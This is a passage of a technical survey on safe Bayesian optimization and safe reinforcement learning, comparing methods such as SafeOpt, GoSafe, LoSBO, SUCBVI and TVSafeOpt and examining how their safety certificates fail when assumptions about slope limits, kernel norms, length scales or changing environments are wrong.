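If the readings are noisy, the agent cannot be sure which trials were violations, so Zhang and colleagues have it count every reading below h + ω as a violation. They choose the margin ω so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent counts every true violation in the run. For 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise, ω is about 2.6 standard deviations. The share of true violations then stays within ρ with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent can also wrongly count violations at a seed state, so if its seed is only just safe, it may hardly ever leave it.

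The synthetic tests used a function of one variable and averaged results over 1,000 runs. With 20 trials, a violation target of 10% and a correct model, SafeOpt reached about 83% of the best possible value without any violations. The new method reached 84.5%, so allowing violations gained very little. With the wrong kernel, the new method reached about 87.5% and stayed within its target. SafeOpt found better values, but only by exceeding 10% violations.

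#### A baseline that nobody observes

A hospital may accept a new treatment only if it is not much worse than the standard one. But when a patient receives the new treatment, nobody observes how that patient would have done on the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) extends the method of Zhang and colleagues to this case.

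Some methods for choosing treatments use earlier patients' data to compute an upper bound on the outcome the standard treatment would have produced. The bound is too low with probability at most ε. A new treatment counts as a violation if its outcome falls short of the bound by more than a tolerance chosen by the user. Giving the standard treatment is always safe, so it takes the place of the seed set of known safe states.

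The bound is sometimes too low, so the agent will miss some violations. Avery and colleagues therefore lower the target share from ρ to (ρ − ε)/(1 − ε). With ρ = 5% and ε = 1%, the new target is about 4%. If the comparison involves four estimated outcomes, each with an error of 1%, the target drops to about 1%.

Their theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − ρ. The proof does not establish this, because the method of Zhang and colleagues limits the share of violations over a run, not the probability of a violation in each trial. The argument does support a limit on the expected share of violations. In the example, the violations the agent catches make up at most 4.04% and those it misses average 1%, so the expected share is at most 5.04%.

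The extension also brings back the assumption that the earlier patients resemble the present ones, or that the designers know how to reweight them if they don't, for instance when a second hospital has older patients.

In tests on film ratings and simulated chemical reactions, the violations the agent detected stayed below the target, and few of them were real. An agent that knew the unobserved outcomes came closer to the permitted share because it had less reason to be cautious. With a small tolerance, the method often fell back on the standard policy.

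### Total violation in a finite decision process

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies an agent that must travel between states without knowing where its actions lead. The agent has no safe seed, so some violations are unavoidable. The aim is to limit the total shortfall, the sum of max(0, h − g(s)) over every step of training. Steps with g above h cannot offset violations elsewhere.

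The algorithm, SUCBVI, starts by treating every state as safe. Before each episode, it does the following.

1. It marks a state as unsafe if even the upper bound on g there is below h.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it also marks a state if every action there has led, at least once, to a state marked for the next step.
3. It plans for the highest plausible reward, using only actions that have never led to a marked state. In a marked state, where no such action exists, it ignores safety.

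The agent may therefore enter any state at first, and the set of allowed states shrinks as the agent finds dangers, whereas SafeOpt starts with a small safe set and expands it.

Let S be the number of states, T the length of an episode, K the number of episodes and N = KT the total number of steps. After n readings of a state, the estimate of g is within b_n = √(2 ln(SK/δ)/n) of the true value. If the agent still treats the state as safe, the shortfall is at most 2b_n. The total shortfall is then at most about 4√(2n ln(SK/δ)) over n visits to one state, and at most about 4√(2SN ln(SK/δ)) over all states.

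Other violations happen when an action has an outcome that the agent has not seen before. There are at most S²AT combinations of state, action, outcome and step, and each discovery can spoil at most one episode of T steps. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Xiong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total shortfall ≤ √(SN) + S²AT².

The average shortfall per step therefore approaches zero as training continues. The theorem assumes that some policy can avoid all unsafe states with certainty from the starting state. The reward lost compared with the best such policy also grows with the square root of N. Xiong and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a total shortfall that grows more slowly than √(SN) in every problem of this kind.

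If all unsafe states are clearly unsafe, the total eventually stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 460 visits to recognise a state as unsafe if its shortfall is 0.5, and about 11,600 for a shortfall of 0.1. These numbers are high because the theorem allows noise with a standard deviation of 1, while g varies by at most 1.

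The bound describes how violations become rarer but is too loose to be useful for short training periods. With 100 states, four actions and episodes of ten steps, the term S²AT² alone is four million. Each episode can add at most 10 to the total, so the bound is trivial for the first 400,000 episodes, even without the constants.

### Reaching a separate region without a violation

An agent that can interrupt a trial may be able to reach a separate safe region without a violation. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt to robots that can switch to a backup controller during a trial. Its safe set contains pairs of a controller and a starting state, so the agent can also use it to find a controller that can take over safely from a given state.

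GoSafe has three stages. It starts with SafeOpt from the usual starting state. When this yields no further gains, the agent tries certified controllers from other starting states, which enlarges the region where it has a backup. In the third stage, it tests controllers that it has not certified. If the robot reaches the border of the region with a backup, the agent ends the trial and switches to a controller that is safe from there. If the robot never reaches the border, the new controller joins the safe set, which can then grow further from it.

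With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never breaks a constraint, assuming the same kind of norm bound as SafeOpt. Baumann and colleagues also prove that the agent comes close to the best controller overall if that controller keeps the robot inside the region the agent can learn to protect. The agent will always interrupt a controller that leaves this region before settling, even if that controller would perform very well.

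In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm, GoSafe first ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to enlarge the protected region. It then searched more widely and found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The rod never fell, but the theorem does not cover this test because β was fixed at 3. A method with no limit on failures found a similar controller after 28 trials and ten falls in one run, and after 18 trials and seven falls in another. It was faster partly because it assumed a smoother function.

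### The case for and against planned violations

On the pendulum, accepting seven to ten falls saved roughly a hundred trials. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fall does. For example, if a broken drill bit costs €200 and a better setting saves €50 a day, the savings cover ten broken bits in 40 days. A rule against any violation can leave the machine at a much worse setting for years. Xu and colleagues add that SafeOpt-like methods spend many trials enlarging the safe set in directions that don't improve performance.

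The evidence that violations lead to much better final results is weaker. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, allowing violations improved results by 1.5 percentage points when SafeOpt's assumptions were true, and GoSafe found its better region without any violations. A stronger argument for counting violations is that the designers may be wrong about g. An agent that adjusts to its own record of violations can limit the damage from a wrong model, as long as the seed is safe.

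Becoming more cautious after a violation helps only if the agent survives it. A rover that has fallen into a ravine may have no next trial. A limit on the number or share of violations also ignores their timing and severity, so a bruise counts the same as a death. Avery and colleagues, whose main example is a clinical trial, warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most medical and other high-risk uses.

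Xu and colleagues give each constraint its own violation budget, so an engineer could let the refrigerant run slightly too hot during tuning but set the budget for excess pressure to zero. Even a budget of zero relies on the Gaussian process, so a pressure limit that protects people also needs a safety valve that works regardless of what the agent has learned.

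## When the assumptions behind the certificate are wrong

Most certificates depend on the designers' assumptions, such as a slope limit L, a norm bound B or a kernel. The certificate error δ limits only the chance that noise in the readings misleads an agent whose assumptions are right, so it does not cover a mistake in the assumptions themselves. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), for example, the safety guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, provided the safety function never changes faster than L.

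Suppose engineers set δ to 1% but are only 90% sure that their L is high enough. The guarantee then supports only about 89% confidence (0.9 × 0.99) that a run will be safe. Averaging more readings reduces the effect of noise but doesn't reduce the doubt about L.

### A slope limit that is too low

One example is a row of seven cells, one unit apart, with h = 0. The largest difference between neighbours is 0.7, but the designers set L to 0.2.

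| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of g | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The agent starts with cell 0, where its readings give a lower bound of 0.9. With L = 0.2, this certifies every cell within 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 units, including cell 3, which is unsafe. The agent may now measure cell 4, on the far side of the gap. A lower bound of 0.5 there certifies every cell within another 2.5 units, including cell 6, which is also unsafe. With the correct L, the agent would never have gone beyond cell 2, so it would not have taken the reading at cell 4 that led to the second mistake.

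Even a bad reading in cell 3 does not cancel its certificate, because the bound at cell 0 still implies that g is at least 0.3 in cell 3. SafeOpt would have little reason to measure cell 3 again, but a rover that plans routes through the certified set could drive over it every day.

Readings from safe cells can sometimes expose the mistake in time. Cells 1 and 2 are both safe and their values differ by 0.5, so accurate readings of the two would prove that L is too low before the agent enters cell 3. A program can check for such contradictions after every reading and stop when it finds one. But it will find none if the values change gradually across the safe cells and drop sharply just beyond them.

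The example shows that violations are possible, not how common they are. For the norm bound and the multiplier β, there are counts.

### Intervals that are too narrow

If B is too low, the intervals themselves are too narrow. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how much this matters. They first needed a β that was both valid and practical to compute. The formula of Chowdhury and Gopalan contains γ, which can be hard to work out. A version based on earlier work by Abbasi-Yadkori uses the agent's actual measurements instead:

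β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The determinant grows as the readings become more informative. Suppose the agent has measured one state ten times, with k(s, s) = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The term added to B is 4.0, so β is 14 if B is 10 and 6.5 if B is 2.5.

Programmers have generally used much smaller values of β. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a β from a theorem. Most fixed β at 2, and others at 3 or 4. Shinde and colleagues let their robot lower β when it is stuck, which raised its violation rate in simulation.

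Fiedler and colleagues tested a fixed β of 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, 27% of the data sets gave intervals that missed the function somewhere, though the rate varied greatly between functions. However, the data covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the intervals, so some misses may lie far from any reading, where an agent would certify nothing.

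They therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, and counted the runs with an unsafe measurement. The final value in the table is the value of the state the algorithm rated best at the end, scaled so that the threshold h is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final value |
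|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The theorem limits the violation rate for each function separately. With B = 2.5 and δ = 1%, the average rate was 0.86%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the limit. This matters in practice because an engineer has only one machine, which may be the worst case.

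A very high B does not solve the problem either, because it can keep exploration from starting. Even with B set to the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never started exploring, and doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds. Engineers also cannot tune β by trial and error on the real machine, since this would risk the failures they want to avoid.

### Relying on the slope limit alone

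Fiedler and colleagues found no way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for B. Many known formulas for the norm need the function's exact values, which the agent does not have, and numerical methods based on these formulas give only lower bounds. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on B.

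Their alternative is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO, the last method in the table. Its safety rule uses neither the norm nor the kernel. It assumes that L is right and that no reading is wrong by more than a known amount E. After a reading y at state s′, the agent certifies every state s for which

y − E − L · dist(s′, s) ≥ h.

This is safe because g(s′) is at least y − E, and g falls by at most L per unit of distance. If both assumptions hold, no violation can occur, so the certificate error is zero. The Gaussian process only helps to choose the next measurement, so designers can change β or the kernel during a run without affecting safety.

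Repeated measurements still help without averaging, because the agent can use its highest reading, which is also at most E above the true value. But normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so no E is certain to cover them all. Over 100 readings, an E of 3.7 standard deviations covers all the errors with probability 99%, which brings back a certificate error of 1%.

LoSBO had no violations in the tests and reached the highest final values. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the tests do not show what happens when L is wrong. In the row of seven cells, LoSBO with L = 0.2 would make the same kind of mistake as SafeOpt. LoSBO's advantage is that engineers can often judge a rate of change from physics or a good simulator. There is no proof of how far its certified set will grow, though it explored well in these tests.

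### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but let the agent estimate it. Their agent also uses B in place of L, certifying s from s′ if

ℓ(s′) − B d(s′, s) ≥ h, where d(s′, s)² = k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′).

A function with norm B can differ by at most B d(s′, s) between states s and s′, so setting B too low makes both the intervals too narrow and the steps between states too long.

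To estimate B, the agent generates 1,000 random functions that fit its readings and computes the norm of each. It may discard nearly 80 functions with the largest norms, and then takes the largest norm that remains. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can only raise the result. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate usually becomes tighter.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of g is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. With the paper's settings, the estimate is then high enough with probability 90%. The agent therefore stays safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, so the chance of a violation may be as high as about 11%, compared with a δ of 1%. This bound itself holds with 99% confidence. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about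 g. Instead of a value for B, the designers must now supply a good method for generating random functions.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. The functions came from a procedure much like the one the agent uses, so the assumption was close to true in this test.

Tokmak and colleagues also observed violations when the assumed norm B was too low. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements with B = 1 and missed the maximum with B = 25, while their method stayed safe and found it. They then trained policies for six simulated tasks, changed the simulations (for example, by adding wind to a moon landing), and let the agent adjust each policy under a safety constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when B was low, sometimes crashing the lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when B was high. Their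 method improved all six policies without a violation. On a real Furuta pendulum, it improved the controller in 30 trials, all of them safe. The pendulum's true norm is unknown, so this result is evidence about the method as a whole but does not show that the norm estimate was right.

Work on the estimate continues. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) includes a test with 50 data points that checks an error bound, based on an estimated norm, at many points in between. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which a kernel defines the norm.)

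### A kernel fitted to the data

A kernel usually has a *length scale*, the distance over which values of g remain similar. Designers often let a program choose the length scale that makes the readings most probable, but this is unreliable when there are few readings. Five similar heights are likely on a plain but also possible on rough ground. If the program picks too long a length scale, the intervals stay narrow far from the data. There may then be no correct value of B, because a function that varies too quickly for the kernel can have an infinite norm.

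Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, use a whole range of length scales instead of the best one. From a prior and the data, they compute a range that contains the true length scale with, say, 95% probability. They then calculate the spread σ with the shortest length scale in the range, which makes it grow quickly away from the readings. To cover every length scale in the range, the theorem also multiplies σ by

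√((longest/shortest in dimension 1) × (longest/shortest in dimension 2) × …).

If the longest is four times the shortest in each of two dimensions, the factor is 4. With 21 dimensions and a ratio of only 2 in each, it is about 1,450. The theorem also adds a margin for the difference between the models' average predictions. These margins would usually make the intervals too wide to use, so Capone and colleagues left them out of their experiments and used about 1.4 times σ.

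With 850 training points from a robot arm with 21 input variables, 98% of test values fell outside the ordinary intervals and 8% fell outside the wider ones. On house prices, with 450 training points, the figures were 48% and 35%. Even with a correct model, about 16% of normally distributed values would fall more than 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. The ordinary intervals were therefore useless for the robot arm, and the house-price result suggests that the wider ones can also be too narrow.

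No agent acted on these prediction errors, but Fiedler and colleagues did see unsafe measurements when they gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long. The method of Capone and colleagues would make such mistakes less likely, but it depends on a reasonable prior for the length scale. The conformal method of Zhang and colleagues does not depend on such a prior, because its limit on the share of violations holds even if the kernel is wrong.

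### Ground that changes

A certificate that is correct when issued can also become wrong if the environment changes. Suppose a rover has measured the safety value g of a slope 99 times, with an average of 1.0, and the slope counts as safe while g is at least 0. Rain then loosens the soil and g drops to −0.2. After one more reading, the average is still 0.988. The average would fall below zero only after almost 500 readings on the loose slope, each of them a violation. Even then, SafeOpt would still classify the slope as safe, because its lower bounds never fall.

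*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) introduces TVSafeOpt, which accounts for safety functions that change over time. Its kernel gives old readings less weight than recent ones, and additional Lipschitz constants limit how fast the safety functions can change. Before each new time step, the agent works out which of its certified states will still be safe.

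For example, if g can fall by at most 0.1 a day and the lower bound at a state is 0.35 above the threshold, the certificate is valid for three days. The agent has to return before then to renew it. States with a small margin leave the certified set first, and the set can become empty. TVSafeOpt therefore requires g to be strictly above the threshold at every seed state at the start.

The designers now need a limit on change over time as well as over distance, and this limit can also be wrong. A low limit suits a machine that wears out slowly, but it would have to be extremely high to cover a part that suddenly breaks. The slope example shows how old data can lead to violations, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

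### A neural network in place of exact values

Many recent methods train a neural network, called a *safety critic*, to estimate how safe each state is, and treat states that score above a threshold as safe. The resulting set is not certified. During training, it may grow because the agent has learned to handle more states or because the network has become too optimistic, and a plot of the set looks the same in both cases.

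*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* presents an exact and a learned version of such a method. The agent estimates a safety value, which is meant to be negative if the policy will lead to a violation, and a joint value, which is the expected reward capped at the safety value. By choosing actions with a high joint value, the agent therefore seeks reward only where there is enough safety.

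The proofs assume a finite number of states and a table with a separate entry for each state, action and disturbance. Under these assumptions, once the table describes a safe policy, the average course of further learning keeps it safe. This is no longer guaranteed with a neural network, which the paper lists as a limitation. For instance, if the network's estimates can be wrong by 0.2, a state with an estimated value of 0.1 may have a true value of −0.1. A designer could require an estimate of at least 0.2, but usually nobody knows how large the error is.

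Even an exact safety value can be misleading when the motion is random, because it averages over outcomes. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state with value 1 and with probability 0.1 to a state with value −1, from which a violation is certain. The average is 0.8, so the action appears safe despite a 10% chance of failure. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that, for every action that might lead out of the safe set, the safety value is clearly negative under at least one disturbance.

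The learned version, JointSAC, was tested in 1,500 runs in each of 11 simulated environments against a learned opponent that applied disturbances. Violations were rare but did occur. The average cost per run was 0.03 in the worst environment and rounded to zero in seven. A safety filter built separately from the task policy had an average cost of up to 0.35.

One practical response is to test the finished policy on fresh runs. The 1,500 runs are split into 300 for each of five trained policies, just enough to show that a policy with no violations has a failure rate below 1%. This result applies only to that policy and the opponent used in the test, and a stronger opponent might cause failures that this one did not. The test also leaves out violations during training. The theorem does not cover those either, unless the agent starts with a safe policy and has a separate method for exploring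 safely.

### Too many dimensions for a grid

Like the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, SafeOpt needs a grid, and it becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. With a coarser grid, the agent usually cannot move. For example, when each dimension runs from 0 to 1, the rule of Tokmak and colleagues, with B = 5 and the kernel from most of their experiments, requires the lower bound at a point to be about 5.1 above the threshold to certify a neighbour 0.1 away. For a neighbour 0.01 away, a margin of 0.8 is enough.

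In Tokmak and colleagues' tests with six and eight dimensions, SafeOpt hardly explored, even with a norm that was too low. They instead place small cubes around the states already measured and give each cube its own fine grid and its own estimated norm. A cube's norm can be much lower than the norm for the whole range if g varies most in distant, unsafe areas. With these cubes, their agent found better policies in both tests.

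Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid in LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO. Each reading certifies a ball with radius (y − E − h)/L, and the certified set is the union of these balls and the seed. The agent starts a local search from several points in each ball and measures the most promising state it finds. The search never leaves the balls, so a poor search can miss good states but can't make the agent unsafe.

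Neither method removes the difficulty that one reading gives less information about a space with more dimensions. A ball of radius 0.2 covers about 13% of a unit square in two dimensions, but about 0.001% of a unit cube in eight. An agent that has to certify a large part of such a space needs a huge number of readings, which also makes a Gaussian process very slow.
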